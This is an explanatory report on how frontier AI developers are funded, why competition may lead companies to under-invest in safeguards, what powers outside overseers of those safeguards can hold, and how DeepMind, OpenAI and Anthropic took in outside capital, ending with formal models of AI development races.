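# How capital and competition changed AI development, and who should oversee the safeguards

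## How AI developers are funded and what oversight of safeguards means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These models can write, program and analyse images, among other tasks. There are only a few such developers. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware and finances, listed five leaders in computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The first modern AI laboratories presented themselves as research organisations that published and cooperated. Since then, the price of computing has made developers dependent on investors, cloud companies and, in 2026, the stock market.

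The same companies decide how thoroughly to test a model, what to forbid users from doing with it and whether to release it. Such measures are safeguards, meaning anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Safeguards cost money and take time, and most funders expect a return. Judging whether this leads companies to adopt too few safeguards, and who could correct that, requires some facts about costs and funding and an old argument from economics.

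### What a developer pays for

Most of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips and data-centre time that a model needs. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts its billions of internal values until it performs well. Running the trained model to answer customers' requests, which the industry calls inference, also uses chips. The remaining money goes mainly on staff, and also on marketing and fees to the companies that resell the model.

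Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. This was a little over half of its total operating costs of about $17 billion. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), calculated that $2.38 billion of the compute spending went on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Research computing took a larger share of expenses at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax (45%) and Z.ai (59%), in parts of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from their listing documents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a March 2026 finding that the run that produces the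 finished model accounts for the smaller part of research computing.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $100 million on a training run today would spend over $1.2 billion on its successor two years later. The amount of computing grows faster, about fivefold a year, because a dollar spent on chips buys roughly 49% more performance each year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found costs growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year, over the longer period from 2016.

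A developer also owes money for chips before it knows how much its next model will earn. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it had bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

### Who supplies the money, and what they can ask for

Donations leave a laboratory the most freedom because donors get no shares and no claim on profit. They can only restrict a gift to a purpose or decline to give again. But few donors can keep up with costs that grow 3.5-fold every year.

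A parent company can fund an AI laboratory from its profits, as Alphabet does for Google DeepMind and Meta does for its own laboratory. The parent owns the results, sets the budget and decides how to divide its chips among the laboratory, other products and customers who rent them. Outsiders do not know how Google and Meta divide their chips, so Epoch AI could give only wide ranges for their laboratories' computing power. Even these profits are limited, and a June 2026 projection listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle overtaking the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year.

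Venture investors buy shares in a private company in the hope of selling them later for more. They commonly negotiate for board seats, a veto over certain decisions and regular access to the accounts. Some invest through convertible notes, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains as loans that investors can swap for shares. Either way, they make a large return only if the company's value rises, so they want growth and, eventually, a sale or a stock market listing.

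The cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have a more complicated position. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and, like Microsoft, they also sell it compute, resell its model Claude and compete with it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion. It calls such financing circular because the backer is also the supplier, and part of its money can return to it as fees. Cloud companies mainly ask for a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease compute for years ahead, often payable whether or not the developer uses it. Anthropic alone has signed commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google and Amazon receive shares without voting rights, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his close reading of the filing.

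Lenders want fixed payments on fixed dates and collateral they can seize if the payments stop. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's chips and data centres. In the largest deal, a company created only for the transaction borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, and the chips are the collateral. The chip company Broadcom, which gains from the sale, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most lenders with that guarantee and an earlier claim on repayment accepted 5.75% interest, while those with neither asked for 8.5%. Lenders have no vote and no share in the developer's success, but the developer owes its lease payments even while it holds back a model for further tests.

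Public shareholders are the newest source of funding. Anthropic (2026) priced its first public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers of listed shares can expect regular accounts and a list of the risks the company sees, and they can sue if it misleads them. They can also sell, which lowers the price at which the company next raises money. Their votes may count for little. At Anthropic, each ordinary share carries one vote, but the seven founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on key matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

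A developer with outside funders can sometimes afford to wait. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, enough to cover nearly four years of costs at the rate of the preceding half-year, even without revenue. The commitments it has signed will raise that rate.

### Why a company may skip a worthwhile safeguard

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it, such as the harm from factory smoke. Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer 10 units. It saves the company 4, because fewer customers leave and fewer people sue, and it saves outsiders 20 by preventing certain frauds. Society as a whole would be 14 better off, but the company would be 6 worse off, so it skips the safeguard, even if nobody there is malicious or mistaken about the numbers.

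A subsidy of 6 would offset the shortfall and make the company indifferent, and so would a liability rule under which it expected to pay for 30% of the outsiders' losses. Liability works less well when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose the 20 is a 1-in-100 chance of a loss of 2,000, and the company has only 500 to pay with. Even if courts always held it responsible, its expected payment would be 5, and 4 plus 5 is still less than 10. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that young AI companies probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win the market, and that both pressures push their care for extreme risks further below the efficient level.

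*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to other firms. Those firms bear costs when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even without government intervention. Competition among the customer firms generally raises that investment. Audits and fines raise it further but cut profits and might slow adoption, whereas subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense. The model assumes that the customer firms are all alike, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. A larger limitation for this report is that this incentive covers only harms that affect the customer firms, which have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

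The most official version of this argument is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts and an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, if a system lets someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product.

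Bengio and colleagues add that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. In the example above, that risk raises the cost of the safeguard above 10. (Economists have built formal models of such races, with mixed results.) Bengio and colleagues are also not confident that the law closes the gap, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with whoever built the application and whoever used it.

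The current edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says only that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch, and it recommends no policy. The 2025 edition explains more of how this could happen. Firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, serving one more customer costs little, and a product gains value as more people use it. Early commercial airlines, for example, had thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety. The first two conditions fit AI well, because Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and far more on research. But the 2025 edition also notes that risky releases damage users' trust, which gives firms a reason to invest in safety, and the airline example doesn't show which pressure is stronger at an AI company.

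The argument predicts that developers will provide too little safety, but they may still provide a lot. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Perhaps the private saving was nearer 12 than 4, since a disaster that investigators traced to one company's model could ruin that company, or perhaps the managers cared about the outsiders' 20. It is hard to tell from outside, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts of whether developers will add the next safeguard if it does lose them money.

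### Frameworks and corporate purpose

Developers have responded to this worry partly by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks usually centre on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will add specified security measures, limits on use and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. In the versions they summarise, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until the model's safeguards met a matching standard, and Meta would not release a model that it rated "High".

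These are substantial commitments on paper, but the company sets the thresholds, normally decides whether a model has crossed them, and can revise the document later. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Another answer is the company's legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI became one in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes Anthropic's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the company's incorporation documents and found that the 2021 version referred to humanity's "cultural, social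 and technological improvement".

In the example, this legal form protects directors who spend the 10 even though shareholders get back only 4. It does not specify how much weight directors should give the outsiders' 20, and directors who gave it very little could still claim to have balanced the interests. Axios expects that some investors may value the shares lower because of the dual duty, which suggests that they think it has some force.

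### Four powers of an overseer

People who call for "oversight" of safeguards often mean different things by it. The word can cover four separate powers: to see, to judge, to publish and to stop.

Oversight requires access to the model itself, the results of internal tests and the record of what went wrong. Developers keep private much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and how the model did in their own evaluations. Outsiders cannot recover this information by repeating the work, because that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Studying the public product is only a partial substitute, because leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they have released.

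Judging means deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable by a standard that the company does not control. This takes expertise as well as access. An outside tester who runs the tests the company requested and hands over the scores may have seen a great deal, but the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Publishing here means telling other people without needing the company's consent. Developers publish "system cards", documents that accompany a new model and give its test results and known limitations, but the company chooses what to include. If an assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement, an alarming conclusion may never become public. Redaction, the removal of confidential material from a report before publication, raises a milder form of the same problem. It can keep instructions for an attack from spreading, but it can also hide embarrassing findings.

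Stopping means blocking or delaying a training run or a release, or making it conditional on a further safeguard. A company's board can do this, and so can a court or regulator where the law gives them the power. A funder can do it crudely, by refusing the next payment.

An overseer's powers to see and judge safeguards don't change the company's gain of 4 from the safeguard or its cost of 10, although any fine or liability claim will need both powers. Publishing can raise the gain, since customers pay more only for safeguards they know about. If the overseer can stop a release that lacks the safeguard, the company must weigh the cost of 10 against its whole profit from the release.

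An overseer can have one power without the others, or have a power but not want to use it. An investor with a board seat sees much of what happens inside the company and can help stop a release, but stands to lose money by doing so. A journalist is free to publish but sees very little of what happens inside the company.

The power to stop is also the power that lets an overseer do the most damage. Fortune (2026) describes an academic warning about the "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The warning is that such directors could harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. An equivalent body at an AI developer might block a safe and useful model, or hold back a careful company while a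 careless one took the lead.

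## 2010 to 2021: research laboratories take in outside capital

### DeepMind and the first ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build machines that could learn any task, while most AI research at the time dealt with single, narrow tasks. DeepMind published much of its research, but it was a company with private investors. It raised over $50 million before its sale, according to Re/code, as cited in *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*. One early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who feared that advanced AI could go badly wrong. He was also a director until 24 January 2014, according to DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014).

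Two days later Google confirmed that it had bought the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that Google was also setting up an AI ethics board as part of the deal. Google did not disclose the price, and press estimates ranged from $400 million to more than $500 million. In The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, Tallinn says that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work. He adds that he did not see the details of the negotiations.

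The public learned very little about the board. In January 2016 Hassabis told the Guardian that it had convened, that its discussions were confidential and that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later DeepMind still refused to name them. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) found nothing new about the board that October, when DeepMind opened a separate ethics unit. However, DeepMind did name the unpaid reviewers of its health projects and let them speak publicly.

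The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the main board, arguing that a body for long-term questions should be set up well rather than quickly. That was a fair point given the technology of 2014, but the silence left outsiders unable to tell whether the board could stop anything or had ever tried.

According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of the board, held at Musk's company SpaceX, and then helped to start a rival. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best developers in a single team, and according to Mallaby he felt double-crossed.

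### OpenAI's billion dollars and its Charter

The rival was OpenAI. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had suggested it to Musk in a May 2015 email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that some kind of nonprofit hold the technology for the world.

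On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company without financial obligations. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. Its funders, including Musk, Altman, Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

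Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that technology giants had joined to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and some later articles called the sum an endowment. It was only a pledge, and most of the money never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover any shortfall. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to stress how little he gave, but it had nothing to gain from admitting that the founding figure was meant mostly to impress.

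OpenAI set out its principles more fully in the Charter it adopted in April 2018, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

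This was an unusual promise to make about a rival, and only OpenAI could interpret it, since OpenAI would judge the rival's values and chances of success and work out the details case by case. The obvious candidate in 2018 was DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders did not trust. Seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had written to Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They probably would not have handed their work over to him. OpenAI never invoked the clause in this period, and its 2026 principles leave it out, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

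### How collaborative were the early laboratories?

The letter about Hassabis is among the emails that OpenAI (2024) released in December of that year, again to answer Musk in court. The company selected the emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI. But they are also good evidence of how the founders thought about competitors, which neither side was disputing.

OpenAI's founders often discussed their competitors. In February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI was announced, Elon Musk estimated DeepMind's chances of building a "deep mind" and warned that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever proposed that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative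 to Google".

Laboratories also bid against each other for staff. DeepMind was competing with Google for talent before Google bought it, according to an article preserved by the tracking site News Sniffer. OpenAI's tax disclosures show that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016 (Kahn 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Brockman wrote in early 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay.

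Open publication also served a competitive purpose. In January 2016 Sutskever emailed Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped OpenAI recruit, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He reasoned that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that everyone should see the science. Musk replied "Yup". Two years later Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

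The picture of a collaborative past is only partly accurate. DeepMind and OpenAI published results that their rivals could use. In 2016 DeepMind, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a forum on the ethics of the technology. In his email about pay, Brockman also insisted that OpenAI must not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But cooperation required little sacrifice while the laboratories had no products to protect and a good idea mattered more than a large budget.

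### Why research began to need billions

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of chips were well worth having but played a "less important role" than the ideas of top people. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and his explanation is the clearest account of why money came to matter so much.

Until recently, Sutskever wrote, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not make a single big experiment run faster. Google's extra chips therefore gave it little advantage, and a university could keep up. Then several groups worked out how to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so a laboratory could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

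In July he said that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. These would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which donors could still cover. But he guessed that Google's main AI team had around 100,000. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. An annual budget of $12 million would have to double almost ten times to reach $10 billion.

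Donations weren't growing that fast. Altman later testified that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Brockman found some appetite for donations among the wealthy people he approached, and a "very large appetite" for investments. On 17 December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Nine days later Musk, who had left the board in February, wrote in a separate email that even several hundred million dollars would be too little: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

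Researchers at OpenAI later turned Sutskever's hunch into a formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, compared the loss of language models of many sizes. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When the researchers increased model size and training together, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. If a developer spends $10 million on a training run instead of $1 million, loss falls by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction takes a $100 million run.

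These returns diminish steeply, but they attracted investors because they were so regular. A laboratory cannot tell a funder when a new idea will come or what it will cost, but it can use a scaling law to estimate in advance how much a given sum will lower the loss. Investors still took a large risk, because the formula does not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring or whether anyone will pay for them. But a richer laboratory could expect to build a better model, even if its researchers were no cleverer than its rivals'.

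### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's first billion

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees (OpenAI, 2019). It called this a "capped-profit" company because each investor's return had a limit, and anything above that limit would belong to the nonprofit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would reach it only after returning $1 billion.

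OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor individually, and in 2021 Altman said they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The table shows the most a $10 million stake could pay under the original cap and under an illustrative cap of 9 times the investment.

| Total return on the stake | Investor keeps (cap of 100) | Nonprofit gets (cap of 100) | Investor keeps (cap of 9) | Nonprofit gets (cap of 9) |
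|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | $50 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $90 million | $910 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $90 million | $4.91 billion |

Up to the cap, an investor gains from every extra dollar of profit, like a shareholder in an ordinary company. A cap of 100 times the investment therefore barely weakened the pressure for growth in OpenAI's early years. It determined who would receive the proceeds of an enormous success, which OpenAI considered likely if it built AGI. The lower caps of 2021 would have limited investors' returns much sooner, but OpenAI said in 2025 that it would remove the caps, as The Information reported.

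The rules on control did more to protect decisions about safety. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and only directors without them could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. On paper, this gave the board more power to stop the company's work than any ethics board had. It was still unclear whether directors would use that power against the investors who paid for the company's computers, because they had not yet had to make that choice.

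Four months later, on 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) called the deal an exclusive computing partnership to build new AI supercomputers. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing, and that the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a product. It said this would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

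Microsoft got more than a claim on future profits. Kahn reported that it held a "significant but not majority" stake in the company and could take a seat on the nonprofit's board, though it had not done so. Some of its cash could also come back as payments for its cloud services, an early and much smaller case of the circular financing that now surrounds Anthropic. OpenAI would not reveal the cap on Microsoft's returns. Brockman saw no conflict with the founding philosophy, because OpenAI could license a technology but did not have to. That was true of any single technology, but a company that needs exponentially more computing every year must sell something or find another investor, so OpenAI could not keep declining for long.

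### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's publication policy changed over the same months. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a text fluently for several paragraphs. It released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had trained and published a model of the same size, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

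Caution explains the staged release of GPT-2 better than commercial motives do. Some researchers called it a publicity stunt, and the timing made OpenAI look worse, since it announced its capped-profit company 25 days later. But OpenAI gave the full model away more than three months after it had taken Microsoft's money. Sutskever had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open, and OpenAI had written in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

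The two motives are much harder to separate in the case of GPT-3. OpenAI described the model in a detailed paper in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. OpenAI never released the model itself. From June, customers used an interface to send text to OpenAI's computers and paid for the replies.

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface. Revenue would help to pay for research, and few outsiders could afford to run such a large model. An interface would also let OpenAI cut off anyone who used the model for harassment or spam, whereas it could not recall a model that people had downloaded. All of this was true, so a cautious laboratory and a greedy one would both have chosen the interface, and the choice is weak evidence of motive. The exclusive licence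 to GPT-3's underlying model that Microsoft took in September 2020 is stronger evidence. Caution could explain why OpenAI shared the model with very few companies, but not why it chose its largest investor.

OpenAI now had a commercial product, which it had hoped to avoid a year earlier. Outside researchers could test GPT-3's answers but could not examine its parameters, so they depended on the company for any closer study.

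### 2021: DeepMind stays with Google, and Anthropic leaves OpenAI

Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his DeepMind co-founders tried to shield the laboratory from corporate interference, and that he worked for several years to spin it off or at least let it operate independently. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders considered a legal structure used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. The Journal also reported that Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

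Google promised a neutral board in 2014, but the one planned for DeepMind in 2021 was to be made up mostly of its owner's managers. DeepMind's finances help explain why it could not insist on a more independent board. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. No donor was likely to take on costs of that size, and an outside investor would have wanted control or profits.

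Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and in 2021 he and six other former senior staff founded Anthropic. Four of the seven had worked on the scaling-law paper. Amodei has denied the common account that they left in protest at OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and its turn to commerce, and has pointed out that he helped to commercialise GPT-3. He says the founders believed strongly that larger models would keep improving and that safety research had to advance along with them, and that they wanted to pursue this in an organisation they could trust. Former colleagues may remember it differently, and his account suits Anthropic, which now sells models itself.

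Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, came later. It never tried to rely on donations, and in May 2021 it announced $124 million from investors, nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had ever raised from donors. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He had backed DeepMind because he worried about AI, and had seen its promised ethics board achieve little, so he had reason to look for a company that built in its safeguards earlier.

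Laboratories with similar values multiplied, although the Charter had described them joining forces as AGI came closer. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they distrusted Google, and some of OpenAI's leaders later started Anthropic because they thought they could do better. Each new laboratory may well have been more careful than the one its founders worried about, but it also needed capital, chips and staff, and it gave the others another competitor.

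## When competition lowers spending on safety: the models and their tests

A new laboratory can make AI development safer or more dangerous, depending on how its rivals respond. Philosophers and economists have built formal models of that response since at least 2013. Their results conflict, mostly because the models use different assumptions about what safety measures cost a company and who suffers when those measures fail.

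### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a very simple model of this competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a working AI of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

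When a rival wins safely, the losing team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount the team loses because the rival won. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone's capability is public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). Undercutting stops paying when

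s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without writing out the inequality.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The runner-up would then have an almost 20% chance of a working AI, which is better than the zero it gets when a rival succeeds. At enmity 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because undercutting the leader and losing are then both worth 0.3 to the runner-up. This lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. At enmity 0.3 or below, the leader takes every precaution.

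A company's enmity toward its rivals depends largely on how much of the reward goes to whoever is first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses this model, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if the disaster would damage the wider economy. Brockman and Sutskever's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" corresponds to an enmity near 1, and the OpenAI Charter's promise to assist a careful rival to one near 0.

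Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill and resources matter more than skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the widest possible gap in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
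|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk rises with the number of teams throughout this table. When capabilities are public, the gap between the best two teams tends to be narrower in a larger field, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. When teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and enmity 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

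Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a close rival has to cut its own precautions. In the model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but if teams are going to know their own capabilities, publishing everyone's can reduce the risk when μ and enmity are both low. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a later model, of states racing for a military technology, and finds that learning more about each other can affect rivals in two ways. They may discover that they are far apart, which eases the pressure, or that they are close, which increases it. AI developers are somewhere between knowing only their own capabilities and knowing everyone's, since anyone can test released models but not internal ones.

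### When companies can cooperate

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team acts alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, asks when companies could do better by cooperating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the problem they describe: a company that cuts safety improves its expected market position at its competitors' expense, but when every company does so, their positions stay about the same and all of them invest less in safety than they would like.

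In a simple model, two companies can each be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 8. If both are fast, each earns 5. If only one is fast, it earns 10 and the careful one earns 2. Being fast earns more whatever the rival does (10 instead of 8 if the rival is careful, 5 instead of 2 if the rival is fast), so both choose it and end up with 5, even if each trusts the other completely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

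Askell and her co-authors name five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the four payoffs: companies gain more from being careful together, lose less from being careful alone, gain less from exploiting a careful rival, or lose more when everyone is fast. The fifth is trust that the others will cooperate.

A company's trust in its rival starts to matter once the payoffs change. Suppose customers or a regulator punish haste, so that a fast company earns 7 instead of 10 against a careful rival. Being careful is now the best response to a careful rival, but being fast is still the best response to a fast one. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects to earn 8p + 2(1 − p) by being careful and 7p + 5(1 − p) by being fast, so being careful is better only when p is above 75%. If the company could also earn 4 instead of 2 when it alone is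 careful, p would only need to be above 50%.

An inspection that lets each company confirm that the other is careful raises p, and so does a record of kept promises. A public promise that nobody can check raises it much less. Antitrust law also limits what rivals may agree to do.

### Does another competitor add danger?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model each firm as dividing scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

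The three economists also find a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms go on racing. To see how this could be rational, suppose that winning is worth 100, that a catastrophe costs every firm 200 whether it won or not, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner expects 60 − 80 = −20. A firm that leaves the race to its only rival expects −80, because it still suffers any catastrophe. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, it expects 30 − 80 = −50. Both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI, but neither gains by leaving alone. (The example assumes that the danger stays the same when one firm leaves.)

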